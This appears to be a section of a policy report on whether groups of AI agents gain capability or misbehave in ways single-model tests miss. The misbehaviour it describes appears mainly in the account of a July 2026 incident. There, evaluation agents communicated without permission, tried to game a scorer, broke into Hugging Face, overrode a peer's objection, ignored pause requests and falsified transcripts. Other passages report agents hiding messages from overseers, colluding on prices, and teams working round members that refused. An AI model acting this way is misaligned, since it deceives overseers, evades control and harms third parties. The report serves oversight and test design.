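| Finance-Agent | Analysing company filings and news | 34.9% | +81% centralised, +57% independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | +9% decentralised, −35% independent |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% decentralised, −11% independent |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +2% independent, −19% centralised |
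| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2% hybrid, −15% independent |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% hybrid, −70% independent |

The average change across all tests and kinds of group was −0.3%, so organising agents into groups did not improve results on average. The effect depended on whether the task could be split into parts that different agents could do at the same time. On the financial test, a single agent pursued one line of search at a time and ran out of budget before it had finished. In a centralised group, one agent researched regulatory news, another company filings and a third operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

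In PlanCraft, by contrast, a centralised group used up its budget on messages among its agents. One agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks on a grid and crafting the item. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

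Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to make results worse. They call this their most robust result, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that. The term that stays significant after they allow for having only six benchmarks measures how well a single agent does, which mostly reflects how hard the task is. The term that measures whether extra agents help less when a single agent already does well has a p-value of 0.105 under the same check, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The rule did fit 94% of the cases on the two benchmarks they added later, although they ran only 20 tasks on each.

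The study's full statistical model accounts for a little over a third of the variation in performance. It correctly predicted the best form of organisation for 87% of held-out configurations. But for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that a hybrid group would do best, and each time a centralised or decentralised group did better. A rough rule about splitting tasks still holds, but a regulator could not use the statistical model to predict what an operator's system will be able to do.

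### How errors spread

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These are estimates, based on each run's token records, of the extra work that coordination failures create. Failure rates differed much less. On average, single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent groups on 63.0% (1.18 times as many) and decentralised groups on 52.3%.

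The ranking still makes sense. Independent agents repeat one another's mistakes unnoticed. An orchestrator can catch mistakes, and it helped most where an agent had forgotten something established earlier in the task. Such omissions occurred at a rate of 8.3% in centralised groups and 24.1% in independent ones. The orchestrator helped less with arithmetic that drifted from the right value, where the rates were 18.3% and 23.2%. Hybrid groups made more of these arithmetic errors than any other kind of group. They also had the most failures that only a group can have, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, at a rate of 12.4% against 1.8% in centralised groups.

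The independent groups in this study did not vote, so their poor results are not evidence against the voting methods that work well on long chains of simple steps. The results do suggest that an operator who runs many copies of a model in parallel and only pools their output may get worse results than from one copy.

### What coordination costs

Every message between agents takes a turn that an agent could have spent on the task. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average. Independent groups needed 11.4, decentralised 26.1, centralised 27.7 and hybrid 44.3. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T for a group of n agents:

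T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

Because the exponent is greater than one, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The curve gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, the latter nearly 22 times what one agent needs. As the group grows, each agent has less of a fixed budget left for reasoning, and Kim, Gu and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents. In their own test of larger groups, however, groups of the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents. A single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centralised or decentralised group and five times as many as a hybrid one.

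A fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also limits what the study can show about a determined operator, who can spend more. According to Kim, Gu and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025, in an account of its own multi-agent research system, that agents use 15 times as many tokens. That system is built from frontier models, Anthropic's Claude, but its token use shows that some companies already pay much more for the extra quality.

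*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in token use for larger teams of agents building web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and rose with further growth, while total tokens rose throughout. These token counts don't show whether a larger team builds a better application.

Groups can also become less accurate as they grow, even without a budget limit. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) uses a puzzle to study why. The program picks a country's flag and shows each agent only a small piece of it. The agents then talk in pairs, with one telling the other which country it thinks the flag belongs to, and the researchers count how many end up with the right answer. The groups ranged from 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o, a commercial model probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

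Accuracy in identifying a flag's country rose as groups grew to 16 agents, then fell. Small groups failed because they lacked the evidence or agreed on a wrong country. Large groups rarely agreed on a wrong country, but often split between the right country and one with a similar flag. In one run with the French flag, four agents lacked enough evidence, 16 settled on France, and 64 divided between France and Peru. An agent that sees only red and white stripes has good reason to say Peru, and a large group has enough such agents to keep one another convinced.

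In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, a summary for managers from NTT Research, the company behind the research, Shaw concludes that every agent past the peak costs more and delivers less. He adds that the peak of 16 agents is specific to this task, model and way of communicating. The puzzle's design helps explain the peak, because each agent keeps at most eight messages in memory, so an agent in a group of 64 can hold only a small sample of the group's opinions at any time. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed swarms. They also note that earlier research found steady improvement with size when agents answer separately and vote, so the decline may come from the conversation between agents.

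Their results on mixed teams help settle the argument over diversity. When eight agents could all see one another's guesses, teams that combined GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 beat teams of either model alone. Shown the same pieces of flag, the two models were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece it saw, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that the piece ruled out. The mixtures of Li and colleagues mostly lacked this combination of similar accuracy and different mistakes.

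### Teams of strong and weak models

An operator with one strong model and many weak ones must choose which job to give the strong one. Several experiments on orchestrators found that the planner matters most, but Kim, Gu and colleagues found that the workers matter more on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research test. A centralised group with GPT-5 as orchestrator and the smaller GPT-5 nano as workers found 19% of the answers, and the group with the roles swapped found 21%. An all-GPT-5 group found 34%. The swapped arrangement also did better with Claude and Gemini models. This is probably because workers do the reading in web research, so a weak worker misses facts that no planner can recover, whereas in building management or tool use a worker often only carries out an instruction. The differences between the two mixed arrangements were small, at two to five percentage points.

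In decentralised groups the weak models did much less harm. Three copies of GPT-5 that debated one another found 50% of the answers, and one copy of GPT-5 debating two of GPT-5 nano found 51%. The same substitution lowered a Gemini group's score by six points. On average, the six mixed debating teams scored two points higher than teams made up only of their stronger member. Kim, Gu and colleagues credit most of this to the strong model in each team. This matters for thresholds because, although a few weak models can replace some of the strong ones, every one of these teams still included a strong model.

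### Have sub-threshold models matched the frontier?

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study, comes closer to the kind of system this report covers, because some of its agents run on small open models. One group of agents used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which was trained with far less than 10^25 operations, and scored 57.0% in mathematics, against 51.9% for a single agent. Each member of the group was a planner, an executor or a verifier and could write only about 128 tokens at a time, while the single agent had no such limits. The group solved only 15.9% of the problems before practice, in which successful agents produced variants of themselves. A group built on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improved from 4.2% to 45.1% with practice, against 44.3% for a single agent.

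These margins are less secure than they look. The single agent's figures are the developers' published scores, which Qi and colleagues did not remeasure under their own conditions. Later in the paper, they describe 57.0% as the best run and report an average of 43.9%, which is below the single agent's score. They also compare the market with the same small model, which is far less capable than frontier models. In tests by Li and colleagues, a single seven-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics solved 69.6% of problems from the same collection, so specialised training improved a small model more than the market did.

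The other results from the market experiment are better controlled but don't test the premise any more directly. In designing efficient chips, a group using Google's open Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat a single agent with the same model by about 9%. On financial research, the trained group scored 60%, while single agents and a debating group scored 45% to 50%. In Harvard's account of the project, John says the team still has to compare a group, a stronger model and a single model with more time to think at equal compute budgets. That comparison would bear directly on whether operators can replace training compute with organisation.

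*AgentFloor* (2026) compared 16 open models, from 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, with GPT-5 on increasingly difficult uses of tools. All 16 almost certainly fall below the threshold of 10^25 operations, since a dense model with 32 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion tokens of training text to reach it. The best open models matched or beat GPT-5 at following instructions and calling a single tool, but fell behind on long tasks that required keeping a plan going. These were single models, but the results suggest that small models could handle instructions and single tool calls in a composite system without loss, while the system would still lack sustained planning.

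A composite can make up some of the gap between a small model and a frontier model by having the small model attempt each problem many times. *Orchard* (2026) describes an open software-engineering system in which Qwen3.5-35B-A3B makes the attempts and a second model ranks them. Only about three billion of Qwen's 35 billion parameters are active at a time, which puts its main training run far below 10^25 operations. The system scored 73.0, against 80.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, and 75.0 for GLM-5.1, a much larger open model. The systems ran with different supporting software, which can shift such scores by itself. Still, a small open model with an addition that takes fairly little compute came within eight points of a frontier model from the same year.

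A similar gap appears between cheap and expensive commercial models. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sold one another information to answer questions about the news. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a single Flash-Lite agent, but the market closed 82% of the gap at about a tenth of the cost. Google does not publish either model's training compute, so the experiment cannot show whether a threshold falls between them.

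The strongest evidence that a sub-threshold model can match the frontier comes from a model working alone. Goemans and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model that, according to DeepSeek's own report, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The base model, DeepSeek V3, has about as many active parameters as Kimi K2 and would need some 45 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Later training adds an unknown amount, so V3.2 is probably, but not certainly, below the threshold. Its result came from longer reasoning, which is an inference gain. A composite system could use the same model and add any gain from organisation.

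None of these 2026 experiments shows several open models, each with known training compute below 10^25, working together to match a current frontier model on a demanding task. Mixture-of-Agents did something similar in 2024, but on a test that measures which answers a judge prefers. Orchard got most of the way to frontier performance on software tasks with a single small model and a ranker. The premise as stated is therefore plausible but has not been demonstrated. Operators may not need to match the frontier to do harm. Researchers found in 2024 that people could misuse a combination of models that each seemed safe when tested separately.

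### Composites of frontier models

Systems that join frontier models show more clearly that composition can add capability. Kim, Gu and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus to test three models released after their main experiments. A single Gemini 3 Pro agent found 36% of the answers, and the best group of them found 50%. The scores rose from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper version, and from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2. The best group of Flash agents therefore beat a single GPT-5.2 agent by three percentage points. All three models have the same score on a general index of ability, so organisation made up for a weakness in one kind of work. The training compute of all three is unpublished.

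Two other systems from 2026 belong in this class: Johan Land's entry for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and Google's AI co-mathematician. Both run on frontier models, so however much they add to those models' abilities, their results are not evidence that models below the 10^25 threshold would have been enough. An operator who replaced the frontier models with small ones would lose both the frontier models' own ability and whatever their coordination depends on.

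### Do better models make orchestration pointless?

A sceptic can accept all of these gains and still think them unimportant, because the next model usually erases them. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and others in which the advantage of teams shrank as models improved, until frontier models working alone often beat them. Their 45% rule, if it holds, predicts the same pattern. Adding agents helps on a task that one agent completes 35% of the time, but hurts once a better model completes it 60% of the time. Noam Brown took the same view of OpenAI's 10,000 mathematical agents. On this view, training compute remains the right thing to watch, and combining last year's models only reaches this year's level of capability a little early.

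Goemans and colleagues reply that better models also increase the gains from orchestration. They distinguish simple additions, such as a search tool or a good prompt, from complex ones, such as a team of agents that plans over many turns and uses many tools. Simple additions help a strong model less because it has already learned most of what they provide. Complex ones only work if each agent can follow a long plan, which a weak model cannot do. Similarly, extra inference compute did little for early models and began to help once developers trained models to reason at length. As a real-world example, they cite the elaborate system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025 to run a hacking campaign.

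Controlled experiments have not settled this question. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that performance rose steadily with model ability, without accelerating at the top of the range, and found no reliable sign that more able models coordinate more efficiently. But their groups had at most four agents and a small fixed budget, far from the systems Goemans and colleagues have in mind. Both positions could also be right about different tasks. As models improve, a single agent can handle today's tests, and groups move on to tasks that a single agent still fails more often than not.

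If orchestration helps stronger models more, a company with a frontier model gains more from running a thousand copies than an operator with a sub-threshold model does, and training compute still ranks their systems in the right order. But a sub-threshold model that improves and gains more from orchestration each year can reach a fixed level of danger even while falling further behind the frontier.

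## Group behaviour that single-model tests miss

The second premise is that groups of agents behave in ways that tests of a single agent miss. It needs its own evidence, because agents may work well together without doing anything that such tests would miss. Experiments with frontier models count as evidence for it as much as experiments with small models.

Researchers call a group's behaviour emergent when tests of each member alone did not show it, so a behaviour can count as emergent just because those tests were careless. It is harder to tell whether the behaviour could have been predicted from how one agent responds to each situation and which agents can see or message one another. If it could, a developer can find the problem by putting a single agent in the right situation; otherwise, someone has to assemble the group and watch it.

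### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal take actions that do not fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, usually at someone else's expense.

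Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. Two agents without the extra training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the fine-tuned pair failed in 31. Each fine-tuned model was following the rules it had learned, so anyone who asked each one which way it would turn could have predicted the failure, provided they knew the two would meet on the same road.

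Hammond and colleagues' example of conflict is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even with the most advanced ones the shared resource survived in only 54% of runs. Testing one agent on its own lake would reveal little about this, because the temptation to overfish comes from the other agents. Hammond and colleagues compare the result with earlier work on simpler learning agents, where one agent taking too much often led the others to take more as well. A tester could measure that reaction in a single agent by showing it a record of others overfishing, but would then have to simulate many rounds to learn whether the lake survives.

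The collusion case comes from the German petrol market, where many stations began in 2017 to adopt software that adjusts prices automatically. Economists later found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in local markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs learned to collude, although they infer this from prices and nobody saw an agreement. The programs were far simpler than language models, so this kind of group behaviour can arise well below any compute threshold.

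### How populations of models form conventions

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports a well-known experiment on emergent behaviour in language models. It uses the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word without anyone choosing it for them. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24. Each agent chooses a letter from a list of ten, shuffled each time. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50.

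An agent's prompt lists its last five rounds, including both players' choices and the agent's score. The prompt does not mention a wider population, so nothing rewards the agents for agreeing as a group. The agent's task is to predict a player's next move as an outside observer, and the program uses the prediction as the move.

Ashery and colleagues ran populations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of three open 70-billion-parameter models from Meta, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. By the rule of thumb used for Kimi K2, a model of that size would need about 24 trillion tokens of training text to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. That is about 1.5 times what Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2 a year after Llama 3.1, so the Llama models are probably below the threshold. Anthropic does not publish Claude's training compute.

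Every population settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 populations did so within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents reached consensus at a similar speed. This convergence was predictable, because physicists had already shown that agents following a few fixed rules converge in the naming game, and the language models' curves followed that theory closely.

Some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Without memory of earlier rounds, agents of all four models chose each letter about half the time. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is within chance. Yet populations of every model favoured one letter.

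The paper's data on Llama 3.1 show where the lean toward one letter came from. An agent that matched its partner in the first round almost always kept its letter, and one that failed to match almost always switched. The two letters were still level at that point. By the third round an agent had one of eight likely histories, which form four mirror-image pairs with M and Q swapped. An agent with no preference would choose M after one history as often as Q after its mirror image.

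| First two rounds | Chance of choosing M next | Mirror image | Chance of choosing Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed with M, then failed with Q | 84.8% | Failed with Q, then failed with M | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then failed with Q | 93.6% | Matched on M, then failed with M | 84.1% |
| Failed with Q, then matched on M | 100.0% | Failed with M, then matched on Q | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | Matched on Q twice | 98.9% |

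Every row favours M, and the row for agents that failed twice accounts for nearly four fifths of the total difference. The eight histories are about equally likely, and averaging over them gives a 56.3% chance of M in the third round. After that, the bias towards M reinforces itself, because agents meet M more often and so match on it more often.

Ashery and colleagues write that the collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". That is true of the usual test, in which an agent has no history. But the table comes from questioning one agent at a time. Together with the rule of random pairing, it is enough to predict which letter the population will favour, so the bias is emergent only in the weaker sense.

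### How small a minority can flip the group

Ashery and colleagues then let a population settle on one letter and added agents that always played the other. They counted the convention as flipped when agents matched on the new letter in 95% of recent rounds. In theoretical models, the minority needed to flip a convention is 10% to 40% of a group, and in an experiment with people it was about 25%.

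For the language models, the share of committed agents needed to overturn an agreed letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48 Llama 3 agents. The 67% was for Llama 2, where committed agents had to outnumber the rest two to one. The less favoured letter was always easier to overturn, and populations of Llama 3.1 that started out agreed on it abandoned it without any committed agents.

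A tipping point of one agent in 48 matters a great deal to an operator, because an attacker would need to corrupt only that agent. The tipping point is also hard to guess from a single agent's first answer, because two models that both look neutral can need minorities of very different sizes to tip a group. But it depends on how often an agent departs from a convention that has worked every time it remembers, which a tester can again measure in one agent.

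Some researchers doubt that these results show much about models in general. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the outcome looks the same whether the agents develop a convention or recognise a famous game from their training data. Ashery and colleagues respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model can recognise a game and still follow its prompt literally, and that memory of the published experiments would not explain why the bias differs in strength and direction between models. The reply is convincing about the bias but less so about the convergence, which a model could have read about. The objection matters to regulators mainly because a result that depended on recognising a textbook experiment might not carry over to agents doing ordinary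 work.

A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), varied population size. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created a new one and sometimes reversed it, and the effect did not grow steadily with size. Above a critical size, which depends on the model, equations that treat every agent as responding to the population's average could predict the group's behaviour. Small groups therefore need repeated trials, while a very large group may be easier to forecast than a medium-sized one.

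*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) applies the same kind of equation to opinions. The researchers measured how likely an agent is to adopt one of two opinions when it sees a given majority among the others. Two numbers summarise the response: β, the pull of the majority, and h, the agent's own leaning. In the standard form of such a model, which physicists call Curie-Weiss, the probability of choosing opinion A is

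p = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm + h)],

where m runs from −1, when everyone else holds opinion B, to +1, when everyone else holds A. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose A is the safe opinion, with h = 0.5 and β = 2. An agent that sees its peers evenly split chooses the safe opinion 73% of the time, which might satisfy a tester. A large population that starts evenly split ends up with about 99% of agents holding the safe opinion. But if more than about 79% of the agents start with the harmful opinion, perhaps because of an earlier instruction or an attacker, the population settles with about 90% of them holding it. If h is only 0.3, a starting majority of about two thirds is enough for the harmful opinion to persist.

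In experiments with populations of 20 to 500 agents, h tended to shrink as the group grew, while β stayed level or rose. The experiments used Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, are almost certainly below 10^25 operations. Their results are among the clearest evidence that groups of sub-threshold models can hold a position that their members would mostly reject if asked separately. The results also show that a tester can forecast the group's behaviour by measuring one agent's response to a range of majorities.

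### Teams that do better work and follow fewer rules

A convention about letters is harmless, so operators have more reason to ask whether a team of agents follows the rules that its members follow when they work alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, giving the same 12 tasks to a team of agents and to a single agent running the same model. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.1, a frontier model.

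Ten of the tasks asked a simulated consultancy for a business plan. Each task was based on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to raise its profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had raised its profits through discriminatory lending, which led to a $355 million settlement. The team consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to imagine their discussion before writing the plan.

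A language model scored each plan for business value, using criteria from a consulting competition, and for ethics, using Anthropic's constitution, its published rules for Claude's behaviour. In each of the other two tasks, a software team wrote a program whose results the researchers could measure directly. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, with treatment costing eight times as much as discharge.

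On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultancy team scored 0.55 higher than the single agent on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. The software teams also did better on the business goal and worse on ethics, by smaller margins. Part of the ethics gap came from the single agent sometimes refusing the job, which received a perfect ethics score. After Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, 78% of the gap remained. Human raters who did not know which plans came from teams also scored the teams' plans lower, at 0.38 against 0.72, although they agreed only moderately with the model's individual scores.

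The refusals show how a team can weaken a safeguard that works in each member. When some agents objected, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. If each of eight agents refused half the time, independently, and the rest worked round them, all eight would refuse in only one run in 256. A tester who knew the refusal rate and knew that agents stopped emailing objectors could calculate this without running the team.

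The rest of the gap came from how the team divided the work. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, but agents told to produce financial projections or search the web usually did not. Any limit the manager left out of an agent's instructions was lost. Reviewers did not restore missing limits, and adding reviewers did not close the gap. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a balanced algorithm approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation.

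A tester could probably catch the narrowing of concern by giving one agent only its part of the job. Shen and colleagues' comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, shows why testing one agent on the whole job is not enough. The table gives their estimates of how much a team's ethics scores differ from a single agent's, and how much the team and the single agent each improved with the newer model.

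| Task | Team minus single agent, Opus 4.1 | Team minus single agent, Opus 4.5 | Single agent's improvement | Team's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 | +0.504 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 | +0.213 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 | +0.171 |

On the consultancy tasks, a company that compared the two models one agent at a time would have found a difference of 0.07, which is not statistically significant, and missed the newer model's better conduct in teams, where the difference was 0.50. On the news task, the newer model was more careful by the same amount alone and in a team, so the gap between solo and team conduct stayed as wide as before.

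The gap varies by model. Shen and colleagues found a similarly large one for Claude Sonnet 4 but none overall for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5 mini could not reliably send emails in the right format and had worse business results than single agents. Changing the team's structure, or its size from 3 to 16 agents, made little difference for Opus 4.1. The experiment shows that an agent that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team, but it gives no basis for predicting how large the gap will be for an untested model.

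Even a short conversation with other models can change a model's moral judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), researchers asked models moral questions individually and then in groups of two or three. Across all the models, the groups gave more utilitarian answers, putting more weight on the total benefit, including in dilemmas about killing. The size and kind of shift varied by model. These groups had no task to complete or profit to make, so business pressure cannot be the only reason that teams and single agents differ.

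### Price collusion without an agreement

Cooperation among competing sellers is itself harmful. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let agents based on language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Harmless-looking changes to the prompt wording substantially altered how high the prices went.

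Economists call this tacit collusion. It can be stable because a seller who cuts the price risks a price war. Suppose two sellers charge the monopoly price and split the profit equally. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit for a month, and then a price war leaves both with nothing. Let δ be what a dollar next month is worth to a seller today, in dollars. If the monthly monopoly profit is 1, keeping the price high is worth 0.5 / (1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 1. The high price lasts if δ is at least 0.5.

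Fish and colleagues found worries about price wars in the agents' written reasoning and used them to help explain the high prices. According to the summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents also raised their prices when rivals had charged more, changed prices slowly, and responded to price drops in ways that resembled punishment.

Collusion takes at least two agents, so a test with one seller cannot show it. A tester can still look for the disposition to collude in a single agent by giving it a record of a market and checking whether it passes up a profitable price cut because it expects retaliation. Measuring the level that prices reach requires a group test, because that level depends on how several such agents react to one another over many rounds.

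Whether sellers collude also depends on who the other sellers are. In a model of repeated pricing, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that differences in patience undermine collusion. In the two-seller example, a seller with a discount factor of δ = 0.4 values its half of the monopoly profits at only 0.83 and would rather undercut, however patient its rival is. Copies of one model with the same instructions don't differ in this way. A market in which every seller uses the same model may therefore be more prone to collusion than one with varied agents, even if each seller behaves lawfully and none has contacted the others.

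### The Hugging Face incident

Experiments designed to elicit group behaviour do not show whether agents would do anything similar elsewhere. The best-documented case outside such experiments occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many found a way to communicate, and some went on to break into Hugging Face.

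OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these figures for July 8 to 13:

- Roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board.
- They posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it.
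- About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The 1,200 agents in CBS News' account were therefore the board's users, and a little over half of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. Within hours they had found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any answer they got by cheating. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help them fool it. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, lists learning about the scorer as the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, ahead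 of finding answers to particular tasks and gaining access that others could use.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the explanation that agents were looking for solutions online. But the company also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct answer, which fits METR's explanation better. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the attack could not have improved any score.

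Some of this behaviour was visible in individual agents. OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The company's later review of training records found that cheating and communicating without permission had become more common while it was training a predecessor of the model behind the attack. An agent left a note for others as early as May 12, and an internal team noticed some of the activity in late May. The security leaders who dealt with a related problem on July 5 did not know what it meant. A tester who had studied single agents closely could have predicted that they would cheat and look for ways to communicate.

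The attack also relied on behaviour that an agent cannot show alone. One agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and stopped. Another agent then posted an approval on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Tested alone, that agent would have passed because it objected. Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. One coordinator, which posted about a tenth of the assignments on the board, appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take such risks.

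Agents got into disputes, interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Hammond and colleagues define collusion broadly enough to include cooperation on a shared aim that people would not want. In their terms, the incident was collusion that also involved a good deal of miscoordination.

Nobody has rerun the same agents without the board, so it is unclear how much working together helped. METR judged that the agents reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It also noted that some of the coordination may have been a distraction, and that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and described those agents as often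 unreliable.

An internal OpenAI model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's leading products, carried out most of the attack. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Both are frontier models, so the incident does not show that groups of models below a compute threshold could do the same. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, which would make the incident more relevant to systems that operators assemble themselves.

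The model's surroundings mattered as much as its training. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. In a test designed after the incident, a model tried to break into infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when OpenAI used ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. OpenAI also estimates that its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

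### What a test of the whole system would include

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across organisations, recommends assembling all the agents and their infrastructure in a controlled environment, as the operator will deploy them, and letting them interact over many rounds. Group failures take time to develop, and a set of questions and answers will not reveal them. The experiments suggest more specific requirements, some of which need far fewer resources than assembling the full system.

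A tester can simulate a group around a single agent by showing it different histories and majorities, giving it only a fragment of a larger job, and sending it messages in which a supposed colleague approves something the agent has just declined to do. These tests would have revealed the bias towards a letter, the pull of a harmful majority, much of the ethical narrowing in teams, and the agent that accepted a peer's approval as authorisation. They work best when the agents are copies of one model, since one set of measurements then covers the whole group.

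Testers still need to run the real group when the outcome depends on many rounds of reaction, as with prices and shared resources, or on structures that agents create themselves. Nobody designed the recruiters on OpenAI's message board, so no tester would have thought to simulate them. The test group should be about the size the operator plans to use, because behaviour does not change steadily with size. The test should also last long enough for problems to develop. The attack on Hugging Face began a little over two days after the first message on the board. Such tests are expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing just to analyse the records of one incident.

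The test should include the conditions under which groups go wrong. On OpenAI's board, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A test limited to tasks the system could do might have shown nothing. The tester should also plant a bad member, since a single committed agent flipped a population of 48. *MAEBE* (2025), a framework for comparing single models with groups on moral questions, includes an arrangement in which a hostile supervisor tries to move the agents away from their first answers. Its other arrangements are a shared chat among copies of one model, a shared chat among different models, and a supervisor that tries to bring the group to agreement. Comparing these shows whether a change comes from the mix of models or from the way the tester connects them.

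Testers also need a complete record of what the agents do, including every place where one agent can leave something for another to find. That record may be unreliable, because METR found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. Reading the agents' messages may not be enough either. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. Mixtral 8x7B, a much smaller open model, did so 16% of the time. Neither model had been trained to do this.

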